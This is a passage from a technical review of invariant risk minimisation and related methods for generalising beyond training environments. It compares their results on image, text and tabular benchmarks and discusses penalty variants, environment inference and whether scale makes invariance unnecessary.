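The last rule overstates how well a method would do in practice because it uses labelled pictures from the new environment, which a developer wouldn't have. It also favours methods whose results vary more by chance. Suppose a method averages 65% in the new environment whatever its hyperparameters, and chance in training moves each model's score up or down by about one point. The best of 20 such models will score about 66.9%. If chance moves each score by about three points instead, the best will score about 70.6%. Measuring the final score on separate pictures, as DomainBed does, doesn't correct for this, because a network that happened to learn to ignore the background will ignore it in those pictures too.

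A method with a setting that controls its reliance on the spurious feature also has more to gain from model selection with test data. On Coloured MNIST, this selection rule raised IRM's average accuracy by 16 points and ERM's by 6. On the real datasets, it raised ERM's average but lowered IRM's, mostly because IRM's accuracy on DomainNet fell from 33.9% to 28.0%. That fall may have happened because the rule used only the final state of each network, so it couldn't select an earlier version of a model that had got worse late in training.

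Avoiding this rule may not stop information about the test data from leaking in. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that it can leak even under DomainBed's standard protocol, through the range of hyperparameters that researchers search. The paper recommends evaluating methods on several test environments.

### Small environments in WILDS

The camera-trap dataset in *WILDS* has many more cameras than DomainBed's. Models are scored by macro F1, which gives rare species the same weight as common ones. ERM scored 47.0 at known cameras and 31.0 at new ones. The researchers also trained models with CORAL, IRM and group DRO, treating each camera as an environment. At new cameras, CORAL scored 32.8 and group DRO 23.9. *WILDS* reports that none of the three improved on ERM and that IRM did "especially poorly".

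They suspect that the fault lies in how they estimated IRM's penalty. The usual estimate multiplies the derivatives from two mini-batches. If both come from a small environment and no picture can appear in both, the two are not independent. Take an environment with just two pictures, whose derivatives are +1 and −1. The average derivative is zero, so the true penalty is zero, but each draw contains one of each and the product is always −1. In an environment of $n$ pictures whose derivatives have variance $\sigma^2$, the estimate is too low by

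$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n-1}$$

on average. Training can then lower its objective by making the derivatives within a small environment more varied, which has nothing to do with invariance. *WILDS* calls for more investigation of this explanation. The researchers also kept ERM's hyperparameters for the other methods, so IRM did not get the separate tuning that it had in DomainBed. For both reasons, the result is weak evidence against the IRM principle, though it is a fair warning to anyone who plans to run IRMv1 on hundreds of small environments.

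### Worst-group accuracy

Waterbirds and similar datasets have labels for both the class and the misleading feature, so researchers can compare methods by their accuracy in the worst group. Qiao and Low ran experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA, in some cases treating each group as an environment, and found no consistent advantage for IRM over ERM.

Treating each group as an environment is an odd use of IRM. Every picture in the group "waterbirds on land" has the same label, so that environment contains no relation between features and labels to compare with other environments. The constraint then effectively requires perfect classification in every group. Group DRO is better suited to group annotations because it compares the groups only by their loss.

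In 2023, Yang and colleagues compared a wider range of methods with SubpopBench. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, followed the same procedure with 22 methods on SubpopBench's datasets and two of their own. IRM was not the best method on any of the 11 datasets. The best methods included group DRO, which uses group labels throughout training, and last-layer retraining, which uses them on held-out data. Some methods don't need group labels for training. For example, "just train twice" trains a model by ERM and then gives more weight to the examples it got wrong. But Bell and colleagues chose each method's hyperparameters by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so even these methods benefited from group labels.

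The rankings depend heavily on the dataset. In Yang and colleagues' results, last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++, another collection of photographs. Across all the methods, worst-group accuracies on the two datasets were negatively correlated. Bell and colleagues rule out saturation as the cause, because the methods' scores varied by similar amounts on both.

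Another problem is that the few training examples of a minority group, such as the 56 pictures of waterbirds on land, may not be typical of that group. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) report that leading methods fail when the minority group in the test set differs from the one in training, even if the difference comes only from splitting the same data another way. Their method therefore protects against changes within each group as well as changes in the groups' proportions.

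### Shortcuts in sentence pairs

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first, the premise, implies the second, the hypothesis. Models can often guess the answer from superficial clues. For example, negation words in the hypothesis suggest a contradiction, and many shared words suggest implication. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, tested IRM on such clues in three steps, from an artificial task to real sentences.

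In the artificial task, single letters stood in for sentences, and an extra letter served as the shortcut. The second step added a marker to real sentence pairs from the large SNLI dataset. The marker matched the right answer for 70% of the pairs in one training environment and 90% in the other.

For the third step, they had to find natural clues that varied between environments. They trained a separate model on the hypothesis alone, so it could use only clues in the wording. They counted a pair's clue as helpful if this model was confidently right and misleading if it was confidently wrong. Among pairs with a clue, they then sampled so that it was helpful 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. They did the same for word overlap on MultiNLI, using a model that saw only hand-made measures of overlap. So they built the environments around a shortcut they already knew they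 wanted to remove.

| Test data | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial task, shortcut always wrong | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| SNLI with markers, marker right in 80% | 93.5% | 92.3% |
| SNLI with markers, marker always wrong | 79.2% | 83.5% |
| SNLI, wording helpful | 97.4% | 91.4% |
| SNLI, wording uninformative | 84.5% | 82.6% |
| SNLI, wording misleading | 62.6% | 65.1% |
| MultiNLI, overlap misleading (macro F1) | 62.7 | 64.1 |

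IRM solved the artificial task completely, but its gains shrank as the data became more natural. When the marker was always wrong, IRM closed less than half of the gap between ERM and a model trained without markers, which scored 88.9%. ERM did fairly well there because the sentences predicted the answer better than the marker did.

On natural clues, the gains are too small to be convincing. IRM gained 1.5 points where word overlap was misleading, but the standard deviation between runs was 3.9. On SNLI, it gained 2.5 points where the wording was misleading and lost 6.0 where it was helpful. Among pairs with a clue, IRM would therefore be the better choice only if the clue were misleading in more than about 71% of them. Shortcuts don't fully explain the low accuracy on the misleading pairs, since human annotators also agreed less often about those pairs.

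Dranker and colleagues also tested IRM and ERM on two separate collections of difficult sentences. IRM did about as well as ERM on one and worse on the other, HANS. They suggest that the clues in these collections differ from those they had varied between environments. The results would then be consistent with IRM removing only the shortcuts that its environments expose.

IRM did best when the clues were strong and common and the training set was large. With smaller training sets, some IRM runs ended with accuracy close to that of guessing, as happened with the coloured digits. A developer could at least detect those failures from the training data.

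### Three sources of textual shortcuts

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, obtained much better results for IRM. They note that earlier results on text were mixed, and that *WILDS*, which includes language tasks, found no consistent advantage for IRM. They wanted to know whether IRM's success depends on how a shortcut arises, so they created shortcuts in three ways:

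- The label determines the shortcut. They inserted words that usually match the label, much as the colours in Coloured MNIST do.
- A hidden common cause affects both the label and the inserted words.
- Selection creates the correlation. They kept more of the examples in which a feature of the text agrees with the label.

The three tasks were to predict whether readers found a book review helpful, the topic of a news article, and whether a film plot was a thriller or a romance. In the first and third tasks, the shortcut agreed with the label for 70% of examples in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the test data, this relationship was completely reversed. The table gives accuracy on the reversed data, with ERM first and IRM second.

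| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7%, 67.2% | 41.7%, 79.8% | 14.7%, 72.8% |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1%, 63.8% | 24.4%, 69.9% | 62.2%, 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4%, 72.1% | 75.6%, 83.6% | 20.9%, 70.1% |

IRM scored 7 to 58 points higher than ERM in all nine settings. On new text that resembled the training data, it scored 2 to 12 points lower in all nine. IRM's advantage tended to grow as the two training environments became more different, and even a small difference could be enough for it to start discarding the shortcut. When the researchers added label noise, ERM relied more on the shortcut while IRM's accuracy changed little. This is consistent with the theory for cases where shape only partly explains the label.

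The experiment's design favoured IRM in several ways. The reversal was total, and in the settings where the label determined the shortcut, the researchers flipped 20% of the labels so that the text would predict them less reliably. They also trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model, DistilBERT. Such a layer has 768 weights per output, too few to memorise tens of thousands of examples, so the memorisation that makes IRMv1's penalty vanish in large networks could hardly occur. Dranker and colleagues trained all of a larger model, BERT. This may explain much of the difference between the two sets of results, but nobody has run both versions on the same data.

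Grunenwald and colleagues also tested IRM on a naturally occurring shortcut, the association between gender and profession in 397,000 short biographies. They picked ten pairs of professions, such as DJ and nurse, and sampled the biographies so that 99% of people in one training environment and 80% in the other had the typical gender for their profession. In the test data, every DJ was a woman and every nurse a man. They also flipped a quarter of the labels. IRM averaged 79% accuracy, compared with 43% for ERM, and did better on every pair. For attorneys and paralegals, though, it reached only 47%, no better than guessing.

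Their last test shows how the penalty can do harm. They inserted an actor's name into 5% of film reviews, usually Morgan Freeman in positive ones and Adam Sandler in negative ones. The language model had also learned associations with these names earlier.

| Training | Original reviews | Name agrees with the label | Name disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.9% | 87.0% | 57.4% |
| IRM, $\lambda = 100$ | 71.6% | 72.6% | 67.1% |

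The strong penalty made the classifier much less sensitive to the names but lowered its accuracy on the original reviews by 4 points. Averaged over the test data, IRM with $\lambda = 100$ was less accurate than ERM (70.4% against 73.9%), while IRM with a weaker penalty of $\lambda = 10$ was about as accurate as ERM (74.5%).

### Causal features in tabular data

In tabular data, each column is a named variable, so researchers can select the probable causes of an outcome by hand. Nastl and Hardt did this across a range of prediction tasks in 2024 and compared models that used only causal features with models that used all available features. Zuo and Wang cite this study as evidence that causal predictors often fail to beat ERM and can do worse, even when test environments differ substantially from training environments.

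Such a comparison tests the assumption that causes are the best basis for prediction in a new place. It doesn't test IRM, since people choose the features and no penalty is involved. Zuo and Wang trace the failure to causes missing from the dataset. Other variables can stand in for those causes, as the cow's grazing time did for her unrecorded health, but a strictly causal model excludes these stand-ins. In medicine, a laboratory measurement can stand in for a patient's underlying condition, and it remains useful as long as hospitals take and report it in the same way.

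### Whether the benchmarks contain reversals

These trials could mean that IRM doesn't work on real data. DomainBed tested each method in the same way, and IRM did no better than ERM. If the conditions that favour IRM are rare, a developer should train with ERM and work on improving the network instead.

The opposing view is that the benchmarks don't contain the problem IRM is meant to solve. Zuo and Wang cite a 2025 argument by Salaudeen and colleagues that many benchmarks favour ERM because their shifts leave intact the spurious correlations that ERM exploits. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concede much of this in their preprint, writing that outside Coloured MNIST, the environments in DomainBed differ in the distribution of the images but probably not in the true relation between image and label. For example, a sketch of a dog has the same label as a photograph of one, and the difficulty is recognising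 it after training on photographs. This is covariate shift, under which Ahuja, Wang and colleagues' theory predicts that IRM and ERM will perform equally well.

On many benchmarks, accuracy in the training environments and accuracy in a new one rise together. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute much of ERM's success in DomainBed to this, and suspect that a pretrained network's accuracy on ImageNet largely determines how well it does in new environments. IRM gives up some training accuracy to avoid an unstable clue, so it can't beat ERM where this pattern holds throughout. The pattern is the opposite on benchmarks with a strong reversal, such as Coloured MNIST, where the colour rule is more accurate than the shape rule in training but less accurate in testing. Likewise, in all nine experiments by Grunenwald and colleagues, the method that did better on familiar text did worse on the reversed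 text.

A reversal in the test data is not enough to distinguish ERM from IRM if the training data contain one too. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) added a fourth environment to Coloured MNIST. When colour agreed with the label in 70% of the new environment, accuracy in the worst environment remained far below the median. When colour agreed in only 20% of it, the two were much closer. If the environment with 10% agreement is used for testing, the three training environments have an average agreement of 80% in the first case, so colour is a better clue than shape, which is right 75% of the time. In the second case, the average is 63%, so ERM has good reason to prefer shape.

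Bell and colleagues propose a measure of how much a dataset's difficulty is due to a spurious correlation. They train one model by ERM and another with extra weight on small groups, then compare the probabilities that the two models assign to the correct labels $Y$ of the worst test group, given its inputs $X$:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y \mid X, \text{reweighted model})}{P(Y \mid X, \text{ERM model})}$$

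A high $K$ means discouraging the shortcut helps a lot, while a value near or below zero means the dataset is hard for other reasons.

| Dataset | $K$ | Best method | Its worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | Last-layer retraining | 87.8% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | Class-balanced loss | 75.1% |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | LISA, which trains on blended examples | 87.0% |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | Group DRO | 72.5% |
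| Coloured MNIST | 0.80 | LISA | 71.1% |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | Group DRO | 75.6% |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | Focal loss, which stresses hard examples | 37.8% |

The low values support the complaint about benchmarks. NICO++ is difficult, but apparently not because of a shortcut, so a method that removes shortcuts can't help much there. Bell and colleagues also found that a dataset based on the unaltered ImageNet-9 pictures failed all their tests for a valid benchmark. ERM did about equally well on every group in that dataset, and the other methods scored nearly the same as each other.

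Other methods did better than IRM on CelebA and CheXpert. This is a problem for IRM's defenders because both datasets contain natural pictures in which a spurious correlation causes much of the difficulty. Its defenders can answer that these datasets divide examples into groups, not into environments where the same correlation varies in strength, so they also lack the information IRM needs.

The 2026 results on text are the most direct evidence on the dispute. They support the claim that IRM can beat ERM by a wide margin when a shortcut varies in training and reverses later. They don't show how often that happens, because the researchers set the strength of the correlation in every environment, even for the biographies, where the correlation itself was natural. A decisive trial would need environments that researchers didn't design, such as hospitals, and independent evidence that a shortcut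 reverses between them. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest studying naturally occurring environments in future work.

Bell and colleagues suggest that developers compute $K$ on their own data and use a method that did well on the benchmark with the closest value. But computing $K$ requires labels for the misleading feature, and a developer who has those can already use group DRO or retrain the last layer.

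## Changed penalties, discovered environments and large pretrained models

Many developers have no labels for the misleading feature, and some have no record of which environment each example came from. Even with good environment labels, IRMv1's penalty misses some spurious rules and shrinks towards zero once a network has memorised its training data. Researchers have responded by changing the penalty and trying to infer the environments from the data. Models trained on much of the internet have also led some people to doubt that an invariance penalty is needed.

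### Equalising the risks

A rule that relies on an unstable clue usually makes more mistakes in some environments than in others. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, penalise that difference directly. The simpler of their two methods minimises

$$\sum_{e=1}^{m} R^e(f) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(f),\dots,R^m(f)\big)$$

where $\beta = 0$ gives ERM. In countries A and B, the background rule's error is 20% and 10%, and the shape rule's is 25% in both. If the risk is the error rate, the variance is 0.0025 for the background rule and zero for the shape rule, so the shape rule has the lower total when $\beta$ is above 80.

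The other method explains the name. It minimises the largest weighted sum of the risks, where the weights add up to 1 but can be negative:

$$\max_{\sum_e \lambda_e = 1,\ \lambda_e \ge \lambda_{min}} \; \sum_{e=1}^{m} \lambda_e R^e(f)$$

If no weight can be negative, this is ordinary robust optimisation, which protects only against mixtures of A and B. Negative weights extrapolate beyond those mixtures. For example, A has 400 cows on green and B has 450, so weights of 8 on A and −7 on B give 50, the count in country C. The same weights give the background rule an error of 90%, as in C. A developer could therefore guard against country C without any pictures from it, but would have to guess how far to extrapolate. In other problems, negative weights can imply negative probabilities, which no real environment has.

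On Coloured MNIST, Krueger and colleagues measured test accuracies of 68.7% for the variance penalty and 66.9% for IRM, a difference within the margin of error. They acknowledge that both methods' hyperparameters had been tuned on the test environment. Their method had a clearer advantage when they also changed the mix of classes, digits or shades of colour between the training environments. With severe imbalance, IRM did not beat guessing with any of 340 random sets of hyperparameters, while risk extrapolation beat it with 2% to 24% of them, depending on the type of imbalance. On four DomainBed datasets, the variance penalty, IRM and ERM were within 1.5 points of one another.

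Equal risks are the wrong target when some environments are inherently harder to predict. In Example 1, the noise in $Y$ has variance $s$, and the squared error of the rule $aX_1 + bX_2$ is

$$s\,\big[(a+b-1)^2 + (b-1)^2\big] + b^2$$

This risk is the same at $s = 10$ and $s = 20$ only if $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. Requiring equal risks therefore selects the rule that uses only the effect of $Y$ and ignores its cause.

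| Rule | Error, $s=10$ | Error, $s=20$ | Error if $X_2$ is stuck at 0, $s=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.92 | 0.96 | 18.8 |
| Cause only, $\hat Y = X_1$ (exact IRM) | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Effect only, $\hat Y = X_2$ (equal risks) | 1 | 1 | 20 |

Krueger and colleagues derive the same result for a similar model, and their simulations confirm it. They tried subtracting the variance of $Y$ from each environment's risk, but this didn't help. In Example 1, the subtraction changes the cause-only rule's risks to −10 and −20, which are still unequal. A similar problem could arise with photographs if one country's cameras take blurrier pictures. A good shape rule would make more mistakes there and be penalised for them.

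### Memorisation and the Bayesian penalty

Lin and colleagues' measurements showed that memorisation weakens the risk-extrapolation penalty too. Krueger and colleagues found that the best time to increase the penalty was after the network had learned useful features but before it began to memorise. A developer can look for that moment without test data, because it comes when accuracy on the training pictures starts to exceed accuracy on held-out ones. Krueger and colleagues saw this pattern on Coloured MNIST and say it needs confirming on another task.

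Bayesian IRM did well in Lin and colleagues' own tests on small versions of Coloured MNIST. IRMv1's penalty is based on a single classifier, and a network that has memorised its data can make that classifier look optimal in every environment. Bayesian IRM instead uses a range of classifiers, weighted by how plausible the data make them. Its penalty compares how well two such ranges fit each environment, one based on all the data and one based on that environment alone. With few examples the ranges are wide, so the penalty depends less on one overfitted classifier.

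### Total variation

Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, changed how the penalty combines the environments. Let $g_e$ be the derivative of the risk in environment $e$ with respect to $w$. Apart from a constant factor, IRMv1 uses the first of these expressions and their method the second:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_e g_e^2 \qquad\qquad \Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_e |g_e|\Big)^2$$

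For the background rule in countries A and B, the derivatives are 0.087 and −0.087, and both expressions equal 0.0076. If the derivatives were 0.174 and 0, the first would double and the second would stay the same, so the new penalty is more lenient when one environment's derivative is much larger in size than the others. However, both expressions are zero exactly when every derivative is zero. With a single-number $w$, the new penalty would therefore also be zero for the spurious rules that Kamath and colleagues found, and for a network that has memorised its data.

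The idea comes from image restoration, where a penalty on total variation (the overall change across a picture) removes noise but keeps sharp edges. Lai and Wang hope for a risk that similarly stays constant over ranges of environments. Their guarantee for new environments requires the training environments, or a larger set built by combining them, to include the new ones. It also requires the penalty's weight $\lambda$ to depend on the representation. Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, implement the second condition with an additional network that takes the weights of Φ as input and outputs $\lambda$. Training adjusts this network to increase the penalty and Φ to decrease the whole objective.

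The reported gains over IRM are mostly small. One test uses CelebA photographs, with smiling as the label and gender as both the misleading feature and the environment. The total variation penalty raised worst-environment accuracy from 80.8% to 81.2% in the 2024 experiments and from 74.1% to 74.6% in the 2025 ones. The learned $\lambda$ added another point in 2025, when standard deviations between runs were about 2 points. Total variation made a bigger difference in predicting house prices, where it cut IRM's squared error from 0.82 to 0.44, but ERM also scored 0.44. The methods' developers reported all these figures, and Lai worked on both papers.

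### Splitting the data by a model's mistakes

These penalties all compare environments, so somebody has to define the environments first. In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) instead infer them using a reference model, usually one trained by ERM. They keep this model fixed and search for the division of the training examples that maximises its IRMv1 penalty. Each example has an adjustable probability of belonging to each of two environments, which lets them search with gradient methods. They then train a new model on the inferred environments, using IRM or group DRO.

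Suppose the reference model has learned the background rule "green means cow" from the 2,000 pooled pictures from A and B. The ideal division puts the 1,700 pictures this rule gets right in one environment and the 300 it gets wrong in the other, so its accuracy is 100% in the first and 0% in the second. If the errors of the background and shape rules are independent, the shape rule is still right 75% of the time in both. The background rule's accuracy differed by only 10 points between the original countries, so its unreliability is much clearer in the inferred environments.

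Inferred environments can work better than real ones. Creager and colleagues report that their method gave IRM higher test accuracy on Coloured MNIST than the original environments did. On Waterbirds, they report an 18% improvement in worst-group accuracy over ordinary training. The inferred environments in Waterbirds mostly separated birds on their usual backgrounds from birds on unusual ones.

But the method depends on the reference model having learned the wrong feature. If the reference model classifies by shape, the search separates the pictures where shape is right from those where it is wrong. Shape then looks completely unreliable, while the background is right 85% of the time in both environments, so IRM discards shape and keeps the background.

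Lai and Wang ran simulations in which this seems to have happened. A spurious feature agreed with the label at one rate in the first half of a time period and at another in the second half, while the invariant feature's rate stayed constant. The table gives accuracy in the worst of four test environments. The last two columns show IRM, with the two halves as environments, and ZIN, a method that uses the time of each example.

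| Spurious feature, two halves | Invariant feature | ERM | Environment inference | ZIN | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% and 70% | 90% | 58.8% | 18.2% | 85.9% | 86.2% |
| 99.9% and 80% | 90% | 43.1% | 47.0% | 84.9% | 84.4% |
| 99.9% and 90% | 90% | 23.3% | 52.7% | 78.6% | 77.9% |
| 99.9% and 90% | 80% | 8.0% | 58.6% | 67.5% | 68.7% |

In the first row, the invariant feature is the better predictor on average, so ERM probably relied on it more. Environment inference made the result much worse. In the last row, the spurious feature is clearly the better predictor, and environment inference helped a lot. A developer who doesn't know which feature the reference model uses can't tell which of these cases applies.

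Memorisation is a problem here too, because a reference model that has memorised every training picture makes no mistakes that could be used to split the data. XRM, which Pezeshki and others introduced in 2024, avoids this by training two networks on separate random halves of the data and using each network's mistakes on the other half. Each network also learns to imitate the other's confident mistakes, which strengthens any shortcut they share. The method still assumes that the mistakes come from a spurious feature. Mistakes caused by wrong labels or half-hidden animals would produce a different kind of environment.

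### Why pooled data is not enough

No cleverer way of splitting the data can remove the need for such assumptions. Suppose that shape and background each agree with the label in 85% of the pooled pictures and err independently. There are at least two possible explanations:

| | Shape right in A | Shape right in B | Background right in A | Background right in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | 85% | 85% | 80% | 90% |
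| Second explanation | 80% | 90% | 85% | 85% |

If the countries supply equal numbers of pictures, the pooled data contain each combination of shape, background and label in the same proportion under both explanations. But the invariant feature is shape under the first explanation and background under the second. An algorithm given only the pooled pictures has to give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. In 2022, Lin and other researchers showed more generally that, without further assumptions or information, no method can recover the invariant features from data that lack environment labels.

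ZIN uses additional information about each example, such as when or where it was collected. As Lai and Wang describe it, a function ρ takes this information and assigns the example a weight in each of several environments. ρ is trained to make the IRM penalty as large as possible, while the main model is trained to keep both the error and the penalty low. Because ρ doesn't receive the label, it can't just sort examples by whether the model was right. In a simulation, with the time of each example as the additional information, ZIN did about as well as IRM did with the true environments.

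The background's relation to the label must vary with the additional information, while the shape's relation to the label must stay the same. The date of a photograph might qualify if photographers' habits changed over the years. A record of which labels a clerk got wrong would not qualify, because ρ could use it to make the shape look unreliable.

Results on real data are less consistent. Lai and Wang tested the classification of land cover from satellite measurements, with training data from outside Africa and latitude and longitude as the additional information. Accuracy in Africa was 61.5% for ERM, 62.2% for ZIN and 63.8% for a total-variation version of ZIN. On CelebA, they found that total variation raised ZIN's worst-environment accuracy from 76.2% to 81.5%. When Wang and colleagues ran the same two methods a year later, ZIN scored 60.3% and the total-variation version 55.4%. The ranking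 evidently depends on details of implementation or tuning.

### Whether scale makes invariance unnecessary

In *Against All Likelihood*, dated November 2026, Lopez-Paz describes the "scaling hypothesis" as the main objection to invariance. According to this hypothesis, enough data would cover every correlation in every environment, so a model would need no separate principle to identify the stable ones. A web-scale collection presumably contains many cows on beaches, as well as cows in snow, lorries and living rooms.

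This argument is strong for the original cow-and-camel problem. When shape determines the label and every combination of animal and background occurs in training, ERM can succeed even in the theoretical worst case, as Ahuja and colleagues proved for linear classifiers. The argument is weaker when the labels are noisy, because the proportions of those combinations then matter too. Suppose the training data contain ten countries like A and B, where background and label agree 85% of the time on average, for every country like C, where they agree 10% of the time. Background then agrees with the label 78% of the time overall, so it is still a better predictor than shape, which is 75% accurate. A rule chosen for its average accuracy would therefore still rely on background, even though the data include cows on sand.

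Tests of pretrained models also suggest that scale has reduced but not eliminated the problem. Larger CLIP models lost less accuracy on unusual backgrounds, but more data alone did not reliably help.

Lopez-Paz answers the scaling argument by arguing that new environments keep appearing, so deployment is always partly out of distribution. For example, no quantity of older pictures includes the output of a new type of camera. This reply shows that some generalisation beyond the data will always be necessary, but not that an explicit invariance principle will do this better than a larger model. The comparisons between IRM and ERM give little reason to assume that it will.

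A very large model might also learn to recognise which environment it is in, as Gupta, Jegelka, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja proposed in *Context is Environment* (2024). Their model reads unlabelled examples from the new environment as they arrive and uses them as context for its next prediction, much as a language model uses the earlier part of a conversation. In country C, the model could infer from a run of camel-shaped animals on grass that grass no longer indicates a cow. IRM would discard the background, whereas this approach tries to learn what the background indicates there. Gupta and colleagues reported better accuracy in new environments. The limit that Zuo and Wang identified still applies, though, since unlabelled examples are sometimes consistent with two different explanations of what has changed.

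### Asking the same question in different contexts

Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, now writes that the evidence for IRM as a better alternative to ERM "was limited". He gives two reasons for the disappointing results. A label carries only a few bits of information, so it reveals little about which features a classifier used, and IRM's constrained optimisation problem is hard to solve.

He proposes applying the principle to language models after training, treating the context of a question as the environment. The user first asks the model which perspectives or irrelevant factors could change the answer. For a list of symptoms, the perspectives might be those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. The model then answers the question once from each perspective, and finally the user asks it what the answers have in common. If they share nothing, the model should decline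 to answer. An optional last step trains the model on the common answer.

Self-consistency, an existing technique, also samples several answers, but it keeps the context fixed and takes a majority vote. Lopez-Paz expects more from varying the context because a language model can write out its reasoning. An explanation such as "I can see water in the background, so it is a waterbird" reveals the shortcut, if it reflects how the model reached the answer.

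The proposal is a sketch, and Lopez-Paz reports no experiments. Its main weakness, which he acknowledges, is that the contexts all come from one model and so are not independent sources. They can expose an answer that depends on how the question was framed, but not a mistake that runs through the whole training corpus. If the corpus repeated often enough that Berlin is the capital of France, all three specialists would agree. He suggests using different models, retrieved documents or experiments to catch such errors. With too many perspectives, however, the only thing they agreed on might be trivial.

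For photographs, changing the prompt may not be enough, because a zoologist's perspective and a farmer's would both depend on the same image encoder, where Hosseini and colleagues found the bias already present. Unlike IRM, the procedure also has no labelled data from each environment to check the predictions against. An answer that stays the same across contexts could therefore still be wrong.

### Matching problems in four fields

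Other researchers have used invariance in training language models. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, wanted a small model to learn step-by-step reasoning from a large one without becoming tied to the subject matter of the examples. They asked GPT-4.5 to extract the logical structure of each of 50,000 problems and rewrite it as four problems, one each in mathematics, medicine, law and science. The four versions serve as environments with the same logic.

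During training, they compute the gradient for each version separately. If the four gradients for a weight have mean $\bar g$ and variance $V$, the update uses

$$\bar g\, e^{-\tau V}$$

with $\tau = 0.5$. Four gradients of 1 leave the mean unchanged at 1. Gradients of 3, −1, 3 and −1 have the same mean but a variance of 4, which reduces the update to 0.14. A weight therefore changes little when the four fields pull it in different directions. The method is a smoother relative of AND-mask and doesn't use IRM's constraint.

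The small model was LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model from 2023. The table gives accuracy, averaged over three runs, on out-of-distribution problems from ARB, a collection of advanced reasoning questions.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.1% |
| IRM | 69.1% |
| Risk extrapolation | 69.8% |
| Best of the other existing methods | 73.2% |
| Matched problems, gradients simply averaged | 75.1% |
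| Matched problems, full method | 79.4% |

The full method scored 14.3 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning, but 10.0 of those points remained when Cheng and colleagues used the matched problems without suppressing any gradients. Most of the improvement therefore came from the data, as it did when Roder and Schweighofer swapped the backgrounds in Waterbirds. The comparison with IRM is hard to interpret because the existing methods do not seem to have been given the matched problems.

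These are the developers' own figures, and some are surprisingly regular. Removing one component lowered accuracy by 3.2 points on each of three benchmarks, and removing another lowered it by 5.8 points on each. Independent replication would be valuable, but it would need to keep all versions of a problem in the same set, because accuracy on ARB rose to 89.2% when versions of the same problem could appear in both the training and test data.

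The full method needed the four problems to match. With unrelated problems from the four fields, accuracy fell to 73.6%, lower than with matched problems and no suppression. Gradients from unrelated problems differ in their logic as well as their subject matter, so the method also suppresses some of what the model should learn.
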